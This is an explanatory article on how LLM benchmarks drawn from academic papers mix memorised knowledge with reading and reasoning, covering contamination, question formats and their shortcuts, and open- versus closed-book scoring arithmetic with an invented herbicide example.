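# Separating parametric knowledge from reasoning in LLM benchmarks of academic content

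## What a question drawn from a paper can test

Many benchmarks for large language models (LLMs) draw their questions from academic papers. Some ask about the contents of a paper, some turn its theorems into problems, and some describe a study and ask the model to predict the result. A model may answer correctly because it memorised the fact in training, found it in a text that came with the question, or worked the answer out. The score does not distinguish between these cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of evaluation in general in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, arguing that accuracy shows what a model can do but very little about how it does it.

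Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights and can use without being given the information again. Context is the text an experimenter supplies with the question, such as a paper or an abstract. Reasoning means reaching an answer through steps that combine premises from the context or from memory. An open-book question includes its source text, while a closed-book question omits it.

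### How facts get into a model

Most parametric knowledge comes from pretraining, in which a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. The weights come to encode facts because those facts help predict the next token.

Models are more likely to recall facts that appear often in their pretraining data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the things named in a trivia question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of correct recall for OLMo, a model with public training data. Larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions,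 according to earlier work reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025).

A model's size also limits how much it can memorize. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, or less than two gigabytes, while its training text can run to several terabytes. The comparison is loose because text is repetitive, but a model of that size still has to leave out most details. It is more likely to retain a famous result that textbooks and reviews restate than a finding that appears only in one paper and its abstract.

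A model may hold a fact in its weights but have trouble using it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained two small models on invented facts, for instance that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the training data repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it contained 24 varied examples, made up of rewordings, questions with answers, and small scenarios. The researchers scored each answer leniently, for whether it contained the fact, and strictly, for whether its conclusion was right. The lenient score exceeded the strict one by 26 to 28 percentage points after repetitive training, but by only 3 to 4 after varied training. A model could recite that Zorvathine melts in the cold and still answer incorrectly when asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay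 solid when full of liquid nitrogen. The numbers will not carry over to the largest systems, because these were small models that received the facts after pretraining. But the pattern does suggest that if a finding circulates only in its original wording, a model may be able to quote it but not apply it.

A wrong closed-book answer is weak evidence that a fact is missing from a model's weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia (not from papers) and checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the passage that led up to it, and whether it could answer ordinary questions about the fact. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, passed the first check for 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent when they answered without intermediate steps.

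The direction of a question also matters. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a model on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A". Calderon and colleagues report that models often fail to produce the answer to a reversed question, but pick it from a list of options as well as they do for the direct question.

### Why benchmark builders like papers, and the catch

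A benchmark item consists of a question, a reference answer and a rule for marking. The usual score is the share of items the model gets right. It is interpreted relative to the score expected from guessing, which is 25 per cent on questions with four options.

Papers are a good source of test questions. Experts write them, so the content is hard and mostly sound. They are dated, and new ones appear every day, so test builders can refresh a benchmark with papers newer than a model's training data. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) trains on 1.8 million arXiv papers from 2006 to January 2026 and builds its test from arXiv papers from February to June 2026. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) draws on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and keeps a question only if a model fails it without the evidence and can solve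 it once it has the right concepts.

A model may already have seen the paper a question is drawn from, because many pretraining sets include scholarly text (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). The Common Pile itself, an open collection of eight terabytes, contains articles from the medical archive PubMed Central and the abstracts of all papers on arXiv, more than 2.4 million of them. Scholarly text can have an effect even when it is a small share of the training data. It accounts for 70 billion of about 3,000 billion tokens in the data behind OLMo 2, according to the breakdown in *Facts Fade Fast* (2025). That study tested models on questions from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic surveys of medical evidence. PubMed holds the abstract of every Cochrane review, so two of the models, which had been trained further on PubMed, had already seen the abstract of every review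 in the test.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or of the material that answers them, in a model's training data. The published data list for the model Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA, 2026) includes both. It contains arXiv, PubMed abstracts and the biology preprint server bioRxiv, as well as the science benchmark SciBench and about 350 million tokens of questions and answers that another model generated from papers and books. A model trained on this data may have been trained on questions about a paper that a benchmark builder later chooses, even if nobody leaked the benchmark.

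The main safeguard is the training cutoff, the date after which the developer says no documents entered the training data. A model can have more than one cutoff. NVIDIA gives June 2025 for the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Super and February 2026 for the later stages, and a careful tester uses the later date. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", both June 2026.

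Outsiders mostly cannot check these dates. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades these summaries from A+ to F. NVIDIA's summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family, which lists arXiv and ["academic papers and patents"](), gets a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. For most leading models, a reader is unlikely to find out whether a particular paper was in the training data.

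### One paper, four questions

Suppose that in March 2026 a journal publishes a two-page paper on velmurin, a made-up herbicide. According to the methods section, the researchers mixed 80 milligrams of velmurin into each kilogram of loam and kept the pots at 20 °C. The only finding, given in the results section, is that velmurin has a half-life of 12 days in this soil. A benchmark builder could write four items from this paper.

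| Item | Question | Text supplied | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is the half-life of velmurin in loam at 20 °C? | None | 12 days |
| Reading | The same question | The paper | 12 days |
| Combining | How much velmurin was left in each kilogram of soil after 24 days? | The paper | 20 mg |
| Derivation | A grower adds the same dose every 12 days. What level does the amount just after each dose approach? | The paper | 160 mg per kg |

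A model can pass the recall item by remembering the number, either from the paper itself or from a review, news story or database that repeated it. It can also pass by estimating from similar herbicides, or by luck if the question offers options. The publication date partly settles which of these is possible. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, two months before the velmurin paper, so that model would have to estimate or guess unless a preprint had come out earlier. Claude Fable 5.1, with its cutoff in June, could have been trained on the paper.

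The obvious way to answer the reading item is to find the sentence and copy the number. A model that memorised the paper could give the same answer while ignoring the text, and the output would not show which method it used.

The combining item is meant to be solved by taking the dose from the methods section and the half-life from the results section, then halving the dose twice, from 80 to 40 to 20. But the model may instead recall the dose or the half-life from memory, or remember the final answer from another account of the experiment. It may even copy the wrong number and be right by accident, because 20 also appears in the text as the temperature.

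The paper does not give the answer to the derivation item, but a model can work it out step by step. Just after the first dose the soil holds 80 mg per kilogram. Twelve days later 40 mg remain and the grower adds 80, which makes 120. The levels after the next three doses are 140, 150 and 155, and they approach 160, where the loss between two doses equals one dose. A model can also use a formula that pharmacology courses teach for repeated doses of a drug, dividing the dose by the fraction lost between doses (80 ÷ ½ = 160), in which case it recalls a method rather than the paper. And if a later study measured the build-up of velmurin under repeated use, the model may know the published result, which would turn the derivation item into a recall item.

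### Why the two parts do not add up

A score of 70 cannot be split into, say, 40 points of knowledge and 30 of reasoning, because reasoning needs premises. Suppose a model answers many questions like the derivation item, without the paper but with the dose stated in the question. It recalls the needed half-life in 60 per cent of them and, given the half-life, finishes the calculation in 70 per cent. If the two are independent and lucky guesses are rare, it scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent. Those 42 points cannot sensibly be divided between memory and calculation, since the score would be close to zero if either were missing. The value of improving one also depends on the other. Raising recall from 60 to 80 per cent adds 14 points for this model, but only 4 points for a model that finishes the calculation 20 per cent of the time.

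In real problems, recall often happens inside the reasoning. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare two solved chemistry problems. The one they class as less demanding asks which molecule has a certain symmetry, and a solver who knows the definition can eliminate the wrong options. The one they class as reasoning-intensive requires a chain of calculations about the oxygen released by 49 grams of potassium chlorate. Partway through, the solver also has to recognise an unnamed metal as aluminium, from the clues that it is common in the Earth's crust and reacts with both acids and bases. Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving relevant knowledge from the weights is a critical bottleneck in scientific problem-solving. Reasoning can also help recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues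 (2026) found that writing out intermediate steps helps models recall even simple trivia that requires no deduction.

Wang and colleagues respond to this by treating the difference as one of degree. They call a task knowledge retrieval when it requires little or no transformation of the information, and reasoning when the solver has to compose, compare or calculate. Most tasks require both, so they place benchmarks on a continuum. For the velmurin paper, the recall item would lie near the retrieval end and the derivation item towards the reasoning end, though somewhat closer to the middle because it also relies on a formula from pharmacology.

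### Which knowledge carries over to a new paper

Readers of a benchmark score usually want to know whether it will hold for papers the model hasn't seen, which depends partly on the kind of knowledge that produced the score. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat et al., 2025) distinguishes factual knowledge tied to named entities, such as the years of Barack Obama's presidency, from domain-general knowledge, such as arithmetic, physical laws or what a university is. In the velmurin example, the 12 days are an entity fact, while knowing what a half-life is and how to sum a series is general knowledge.

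Entity facts from old papers help little with a new one, but general knowledge is as useful as before, and a model could hardly read the paper without it. Most attempts to remove memorized knowledge therefore target only entity facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces the names of people, places and events in the pretraining data with placeholders, so that the model has no names to attach facts to.

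Gu and colleagues worked with entries from Wikidata, a public database, where the line is fairly clear, but it is less clear in scientific writing. They count proper nouns as named entities, but a paper's specific findings, such as the melting point of an alloy or the error rate of a surgical technique, may contain no proper nouns. For papers, it is more useful to ask whether a model could have learned the premise from standard teaching material in the field or only from this paper and later work based on it.

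Benchmarks also become less meaningful as newer models learn more facts about entities. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 set of multi-step questions based on encyclopedia text rather than papers. Its builders designed the questions so that models could not answer them without the reference text, but Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26 per cent without any documents, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Part of any recent open-book score on MuSiQue may therefore come from memory.

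Testing on unseen material does not fully separate memory from reasoning either. If a model gets the velmurin derivation right on a paper from after its cutoff, it has at least not remembered the paper. If it fails, Gu and colleagues point out, the chain of steps may be too long for it, or it may lack background that it would normally rely on. Memory is useful when a doctor asks a model about established treatments, but a score that depends on memory can mislead when it is used to predict how the model will handle new work.

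A single score on a single set of items cannot resolve these ambiguities, so experimenters change something and watch how the score moves. They have six things to vary:

- the form of the question, from a sentence of the paper with "12 days" blanked out (a cloze question) to the derivation of the 160 mg
- the text that comes with it: the full paper, the abstract, the paper without its results, or nothing
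- the date of the paper, before or after the training cutoff
- the facts in the text, for example a new name for velmurin or a half-life of 30 days in place of 12
- the knowledge supplied alongside the question, such as a line explaining that equal doses at equal intervals build up to a ceiling
- the amount of reasoning, from an immediate answer to pages of working

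## Question formats and the shortcuts they allow

A benchmark builder can turn the same finding into many forms of question, and each form leaves a model some way to succeed that the builder did not intend. For the velmurin paper, seven common formats might look like this:

| Format | Item | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | What is the half-life of velmurin in loam at 20 °C? Options: 3, 7, 12 or 45 days | 12 days |
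| Extracted answer | The same question without options | 12 days, with the sentence that gives it |
| Cloze | "Velmurin has a half-life of ___ in loam." | 12 days |
| Several passages | How much velmurin was left in each kilogram of soil after 24 days? | 20 mg |
| Unanswerable | What is the half-life of velmurin in clay? | The paper gives no figure for clay |
| False premise | Why did velmurin break down faster in clay than in loam? | The researchers tested only loam |
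| Planted error | A copy of the paper with an added sentence: "After 24 days, half of the velmurin remained." | A quarter would remain, not half |

### Multiple choice and the options-only test

A multiple-choice item lists the right answer alongside wrong options, known as distractors. The item is easy to mark, but the model only has to recognise the answer, not produce it. The model may rule out options it knows to be false, or pick one because it looks different from the rest.

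The options-only test shows how much of a score could arise this way. The experimenter shows the model the options without the question and compares its score with chance. If the number of options varies, chance is the average across questions of one divided by the number of options. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), which uses exam questions and not papers, reports a chance score of 25.04 per cent for its test set. The study also pairs each question with the options of a different question. A model that relies on the question should then fall to chance, so any score above chance must come from the options.

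In an early version of the test, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options, after a few solved examples. The options came from school science questions (ARC), college-level exam questions (MMLU) and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the likeliest ending to an everyday scene. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat always picking the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. The highest score, 58.5 per cent for Llama 2, came on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones.

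Memorisation was an obvious possible explanation for the options-only results. To test this, the researchers showed the question with four copies of the correct answer, or with blank options, so that only a model that had memorised the answer's letter could pass. Scores barely rose above the baseline, so memorised letters are an unlikely explanation. However, a model that remembered the wording of the right answer would fail this check and still do well on the options-only test.

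Some models work out the missing question from the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models, all of which scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7 per cent on ARC from the options alone. The researchers also read three models' written reasoning on ARC. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original 83 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it chose a wrong one. Other correct answers relied on shallower cues. One question was about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, picked the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas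 stove, the model no longer got it right.

A high options-only score therefore does not prove that the items are bad. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) flags an item only if models can solve it from the options alone and the question they infer from them differs from the real one. Its best automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 82 per cent of these decisions.

A model can also be trained to exploit the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. This score measures how much information the options carry, but a model may use less of it when it also has the question. The simplest remedy is to remove the options and have a second model compare each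 free-form answer with the reference answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this method's agreement with a rule-based checker was 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement. Multiple-choice marking of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to models that could not produce the answer themselves.

### Extracted answers and blanks

Without answer options, the model has to find the answer in the text. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) has 6,211 questions on 494 open-access papers from eight fields, and its "lookup" questions have this format. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each question, its expected answer and, where the paper allowed, two or three passages that each support the answer. The model under test answers and quotes its evidence, and a program checks that the quotes appear in the paper.

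A lookup question often shares words with the sentence that answers it, so a model can pass by matching them without understanding much of the paper. All eight models tested averaged at least 4.8 out of 5 for factual accuracy on these questions. The quotation check separated the models better, with between 70 and 84.5 per cent of each model's quotations appearing in the paper across all question types. But a genuine quotation does not show where the answer came from, because a model that already remembers that the answer is 12 days can look for a sentence containing that figure and quote it afterwards.

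Cloze items are even easier to make, since a script can copy a sentence and blank out a number or a term. Filling in the blank is close to what a model does throughout pretraining. With the paper, the model only needs to find the sentence. Without it, the model can succeed by recalling the sentence or guessing a likely answer. Blanking out a distinctive value makes guessing harder, but the item still tests memory of a sentence rather than the ability to use what it states. O'Neill and colleagues found that the two do not always occur together.

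### Questions that join several passages

A question of this type is sound only if no single passage contains the answer. *ResearchQA* tries to ensure this by having Gemini fill in a form for each question, with evidence from at least two sections and a sentence explaining how they connect, for instance that the methods section gives the number of patients and a table gives the effect size. The model under test gets credit for each section it quotes, so quoting two out of three earns 0.67. Coverage on these questions ranged from 54 to 96 per cent across the eight models, a wider spread than on any other type.

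The form can show that Gemini named two sections, but not that the answer is missing from a third. The abstract or conclusion often states the comparison needed to answer such a question, and a model can then answer from that one sentence. A model may also recall one of the parts from memory, such as velmurin's half-life.

Chained questions show more clearly where a model fails, because the builder marks every step. *VariantBench* (2026) covers research on how genes affect patients' responses to drugs. Models got more than 60 per cent of its individual steps right but completed only 13.6 per cent of the chains. A model that got each of four independent steps right 60 per cent of the time would complete about 13 per cent of chains, so the low figure need not mean that models are especially bad at joining steps.

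### Questions the paper cannot answer

Imran and Solanky put unanswerable questions and questions with false premises in one "adversarial" category. They instruct Gemini to write a question that sounds plausible enough to fool a careless reader, such as one about the placebo group in a study that had none, or about why the researchers used Bayesian methods when they did not. Gemini also has to state in one sentence what is wrong with the question, write the correct response, and record whether a model should decline to answer.

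A model that refuses everything would pass every false-premise question, so a builder has to mix them with ordinary questions. Marking the answers is harder. *ResearchQA* first accepted only quotations from a prepared list of passages that refuted the premise. It then changed the rule to give full marks to any model that refuses, or whose quotations all occur in the paper. That raised scores by about 65 percentage points without any change in the models' behaviour. Under the new rule, a model can accept the false premise, quote genuine but irrelevant sentences and still get full marks, although a separate grade for accuracy should catch some of these cases.

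The reported scores range from 47.8 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 87.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1. The eight models answered a sample of 100 questions. All their scores on this category are multiples of 1/23, which suggests that only 23 of the questions belonged to it. The gap between 87.0 and the next score, 78.3, would then amount to two questions.

Memory can hurt a model on unanswerable questions. Suppose another laboratory has measured a half-life of 30 days for velmurin in clay. A model that gives this figure is right about velmurin but fails the item, because the paper it was supposed to use does not report that result. These questions can therefore expose a model that answers from what it learned in training when told to use only the text.

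### Planted errors

In error-detection items, an expert or a model inserts a mistake into a sound text, and the model under test has to find it. A change of style may reveal the mistake, and *FLAWS* (2025), which inserted errors into peer-reviewed papers, lists avoiding such traces among its main difficulties. A model may also remember the original paper and notice the difference. Even so, the best model on *FLAWS*, GPT-5, located only 39.1 per cent of the errors with ten guesses for each. Some errors are visible within a section, but *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) points out that others emerge only when a reader compares distant parts of a paper.

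*SciReview*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, aims for errors that a model cannot find by lookup. Domain experts take research texts written by themselves or other specialists, insert a few mistakes that look reasonable in context but have serious consequences, and explain each one. The protocol excludes errors that contradict a single known fact, such as a wrong physical constant, and false assertions that nothing in the text supports. It also excludes altered definitions that leave the passage consistent, because only a reader who already knew the standard definition could object. A second abstract for *SciReview* instead describes the last exclusion as items that break the text's internal coherence. In either version, a reader should find the remaining errors by working through the argument again. The added sentence in the velmurin table would qualify if finding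 it requires calculating that two half-lives leave a quarter.

The builders rated each error's difficulty by whether frontier models could find it, then tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, 62 per cent on average. When any false alarm disqualified the whole attempt, its score fell to 10 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45 per cent. No model found every error in more than one item.

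The builders take the drop as a sign that high recall can hide surface pattern-matching. That is possible, since a model that flags anything suspicious will catch some real errors. But GPT-5.4 may also have derived the right objections and then added doubtful ones, which the strict rule penalizes just as heavily. Telling these two cases apart would require comparing the models' explanations with the experts'.

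### Questions from peer review, and an argument about memory

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from reviews of computer science papers and the authors' replies, collected from the public site OpenReview. GPT-4o split each exchange into single comments with their replies. GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote these as questions with answers or as claims to judge true or false. If a reviewer of the velmurin paper had called the choice of 20 °C puzzling, the question might be "Why did the researchers keep the pots at 20 °C?"

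A filter then removed comments about typos and replies that depended on outside links or only promised future work. For the validation and test sets, human annotators picked the better of the two versions or wrote their own, and checked that the final paper contained the answer. The annotators and the reviewers who checked their work threw out a further 8.87 per cent of the items. The test set has 2,787 questions on 200 papers from 2024.

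The models receive the paper, but they may have already read it in training, along with the reviews and replies. Rewriting makes the exact wording harder to recall but leaves the facts unchanged. About a quarter of the items are true-or-false claims, on which guessing is right half the time on average.

Chen and colleagues argue that memory cannot be the main source of the scores, because if it were, newer models would always do better, and they do not. This argument can be checked against their results below, which are scores out of 100 that combine correctness and completeness on the open questions.

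| Older and newer model | Score | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | 68.2, 65.4 | 1,717, 1,809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 | 58.5, 64.6 | 2,110, 3,925 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | 60.8, 61.5 | 1,742, 1,929 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, V3.2 | 56.3, 56.9 | 1,494, 1,509 |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 | 59.2, 53.0 | 2,128, 1,210 |

Chen and colleagues report mixed results, with scores rising in three pairs and falling in two. But their prediction holds only if the newer model in each pair was trained on more of the test papers. All ten models came out in 2025, and the papers were available as preprints by 2024 (AnimateDiff and Eureka, for example, appeared in 2023). Both models in a pair could have been trained on most of the papers, in which case memorization would give no particular reason to expect a rise. The accepted papers in the benchmark also have at least 50 citations each,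 and models tend to have learned such papers.

Newer models also differ from their predecessors in ways such as size, training methods and style. The two models whose scores changed most also had the largest changes in answer length. Claude's answers nearly doubled in length and its score rose by six points, while GLM's answers shrank by over 40 per cent and its score fell by six. A longer answer can include more of the points a grader is looking for. Five pairs of models are too few to establish that length was the cause, but they do show that a newer model's score can change for reasons unrelated to memory.

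Another result in *RPC-Bench* is better evidence that the supplied text matters. GPT-5 scored 68.2 with the text of the paper and 57.1 with images of its first 15 pages. The model's memory was the same both times, so the 11-point difference came from the input. Some of the other 57 points might still come from remembered answers, and asking the same questions without the paper would test this.

### When a model writes the questions

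Writing questions by hand is slow, so many benchmark builders have a model write some or all of them. These questions tend to be too easy. *ResearchQA* began with only lookup questions, and its builders added harder types after finding that current models answered nearly all of the first set correctly.

A model that writes benchmark questions can also give away the answers. It may put the answer in the question, as in "How does the 12-day half-life of velmurin affect its persistence?", or write wrong options that do not resemble the right one. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4 Turbo was used to raise the number of options from four to ten. This cut chance accuracy from 25 to 10 per cent, but the accuracy of Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which is given only the options, rose from 39 to 41 per cent. The classifier reached 61 per cent on a version of MMLU for which a model had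 written the questions and all the options from documents. Many benchmark builders now produce questions from papers this way.

Errors in the answer key are harder to notice, and they lower the scores of models that read the paper correctly. In MMLU-Pro items, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found implausible distractors and questions with more than one correct option. The annotators of *RPC-Bench* kept a model's wording for 81 per cent of the questions but only 34 per cent of the answers, and rewrote the rest. Nobody has reviewed *ResearchQA* this way, and its team only spot-checked items during development.

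Having another model check the questions may not help much. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), two model judges rated multiple-choice questions on a five-point scale. Both scored model-written questions slightly higher than questions vetted by human experts from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. With Gemini as judge, the averages were 4.89 for Gemini's own questions and 4.80 for the SAT's. The differences are small, but a judge that favors the style of model-written text is unlikely to catch its typical faults.

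Errors shared by the question writer and the tested model are the worst case for separating memory from reading. Suppose the writer remembers from another source that velmurin's half-life is 15 days, and puts that in the answer key instead of the paper's 12. A model with the same false memory will be marked correct, and one that reads the paper will be marked wrong. The writer's knowledge can also distort comparisons between older and newer papers, because the writer has probably read the older ones.

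## Testing with the paper and without it

The most direct way to find out how much a paper contributes to a model's score is to ask the model the same questions with and without the paper, keeping everything else the same. If the model still gives velmurin's half-life as 12 days without the paper, it either remembered the figure or guessed it.

Keeping everything else the same takes some care. Some questions make no sense without the paper. For example, "How much was left after 24 days?" needs the name of the compound and the dose. The model also needs the same room to reason in both runs, because Gekhman and colleagues found that writing out steps helps models recall facts. Technical settings matter too. In *Evaluating Compressed Memory*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) ran one model on 11,313 trivia questions (not questions about papers) and changed only how many questions it processed at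 once, from one to four. The prompts were identical, but 9,905 answers changed. The share of outputs that contained an accepted answer rose from 51.6 to 57.0 per cent. F1, a measure of word overlap that penalises both missing and extra words, fell from 43.5 to 19.4, probably in part because the answers became more than twice as long. An experimenter who used different settings with and without the paper could easily mistake a shift of this size for an effect of the paper.

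The prompt must also tell the model what to do when it does not know the answer. If the question is about a herbicide that was not in the training data, one model will decline to answer and another will guess 20 days. Without this instruction, the closed-book score depends partly on how cautious the developer made the model.

Two recent benchmarks give models opposite instructions for answering without the document. In *RECON*, a benchmark of long invented case files, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) told models to rely on prior knowledge and to abstain when they were not confident. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which has 2,250 questions on public PDF documents such as financial filings and government reports, told six models to guess from the question alone. They got between 9.1 and 15.2 per cent right, with an average of 11.2. The researchers attributed about 3 points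 of this average to lucky guesses on yes/no and other two-way questions, and the other 8 to facts the models had memorised. The estimate for memorisation may be too high, because a model can sometimes infer an answer from the wording of a question without having seen the document.

### Counting the results

Suppose we prompt a model to answer 200 four-option questions about papers and to always pick an option. It gets 160 right with the papers and 90 without them.

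| | Right without the paper | Wrong without the paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the paper | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong with the paper | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Context gain is the open-book score minus the closed-book score, here 80 − 45 = 35 percentage points. Only the questions on which the two runs disagree affect it, so *Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that read documents as page images, calculates such gains from those questions alone. In our example, the model answered 80 of the 200 questions correctly only with the paper and 10 correctly only without it, and (80 − 10)/200 is again 35 points. McNemar's test uses the same two counts to give the probability of a split at least this uneven if the paper made no difference. The 90 disagreements would then divide roughly evenly, and a split of 80 to 10 would almost never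 happen.

Some of the 90 closed-book successes are lucky guesses. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among *m* options on the rest, its expected closed-book score is *c* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. Solving for *k* gives the guessing correction:

*k* = (*c* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

With *c* = 0.45 and *m* = 4, this is 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. The model knew about 53 of the 200 answers and guessed on the other 147, getting a quarter of those, about 37, right.

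The correction also accounts for the 10 questions that the model got right only without the paper, so the paper need not have misled it. Suppose the model still gets its 53 known answers right when it has the paper. All 40 of its open-book errors then fall among the other 147 questions, an error rate of 27 per cent. At that rate, it would miss about 10 of the 37 questions it had guessed correctly, as in the table.

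The 80 questions that the model got right both ways are harder to interpret. By the same arithmetic, it knew the answers to about 53 of them, and the other 27 or so were lucky guesses that it then got right with the paper. The closed-book run shows that the model could answer the 53 from memory, but not whether it did so when it had the paper, because its output would be the same either way. We also can't tell which questions belong to the 53. Correcting the open-book score for guessing gives 147 answers that the model could find and 13 lucky guesses. Reading therefore accounts for between 94 (147 − 53) and 147 of the 160 correct answers, and these two runs cannot narrow that range.

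The prompt's rule on guessing also changes the context gain. A model with the same abilities that abstained whenever it did not know would get 147 right with the paper and 53 without it, a gain of 47 points instead of 35. Guessing shrinks the gain because the model guesses on more questions without the paper. With *m* options, the uncorrected gain is 1 − 1/*m* times the gain without guessing, here three quarters.

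A benchmark can correct for guessing in its scoring. On questions with six options and one right answer, Moharir and colleagues deduct 0.2 points for a wrong answer and give nothing for an abstention, so random guessing earns zero on average. If a model answers every question, its average score equals its accuracy corrected for guessing.

All this assumes that a model picks at random when it does not know the answer. The options-only tests described earlier show that models often do better than chance. A model that could always rule out two of the four options would score 50 per cent without knowing a single answer, which is more than the 45 per cent in the example. The estimate of 53 known answers is therefore an upper limit when the options contain clues. Questions without options avoid this problem, but they have no fixed chance level to subtract.

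The normalised score is useful when an experimenter supplies something in between, such as the abstract alone. It expresses the gain from that input as a share of the gain from the full text:

(*F* − *F*_closed) / (*F*_full − *F*_closed)

*F* is the score with the input under study, *F*_closed the closed-book score and *F*_full the score with the full text. If the model in the example got 125 questions right with only the abstracts, its normalised score would be (125 − 90)/(160 − 90) = 0.5, so the abstracts would provide half the benefit of the full papers. The normalised score is unstable when the full text adds little. If a model gets 87.5 closed-book and 88.0 with the full text, half a point of noise can move its normalised score from 0 to 1.

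### Results with the text removed

PubMedQA, a dataset that Qiao Jin and colleagues released in 2019, takes its questions from the titles of biomedical papers that are phrased as questions. The answer is yes, no or maybe, and the conclusion of the abstract usually states it. In the main setting, called "reasoning-required", the model gets the abstract without the conclusion and has to judge the answer from the reported results. In the "reasoning-free" setting, it gets the conclusion and only needs to recognise what it means. A lower score in the reasoning-required setting therefore reflects the difficulty of interpreting results. Neither setting is closed-book, and a model trained on PubMed abstracts may remember the missing conclusion.

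The guessing correction also goes wrong on PubMedQA, where "yes" is the right answer to 55.2 per cent of the test questions. With *m* = 3, the corrected score would imply that a model that always answered "yes" knew a third of the answers. The sensible baseline for a set like this is the score from always giving the most common answer.

TutorEval shows how much the gain depends on the questions. For *Language Models as Science Tutors*, Chevalier, Geng and colleagues (2024) had 17 researchers with teaching experience write 834 questions that a student might ask about 202 science textbook chapters. The researchers also listed the key points of a good answer, and GPT-4 graded the models' answers against the list. Of the questions, 464 refer to the chapter and 370 can be understood without it. Scores are out of 100.

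| Model | Questions | With the chapter | Without it | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Refer to the chapter | 83.4 | 67.2 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4 | Stand alone | 88.0 | 87.5 | 0.5 |
| Llemma-34B-MathMix | Refer to the chapter | 54.9 | 42.9 | 12.0 |
| Llemma-34B-MathMix | Stand alone | 60.1 | 57.6 | 2.5 |

GPT-4 is an old model, but the pattern is still instructive. On the questions that stand alone, seeing the chapter barely raised its score, so a high open-book score on them would be little evidence that it can use a text. More surprisingly, it scored 67.2 on questions about a chapter it could not see. This is partly because textbooks contain standard material, which a model can learn from many sources. The chapters also came from libretexts.org, which often appears in training data, and the grader gave partial credit, so a wrong or vague answer could still earn some marks. On the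 203 questions that refer to the chapter and have their answer in it, GPT-4 gained more from seeing the chapter, rising from 63.0 to 89.6. The subgroup scores do not quite average to the totals in the table, so this split is rough.

Models have scored much lower on closed-book questions about the findings of individual papers. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7's memory of 180 papers, and the model reported recalling 14. The researchers also asked for the size of the main effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. None of the recalled values came within 0.2 of the published one.

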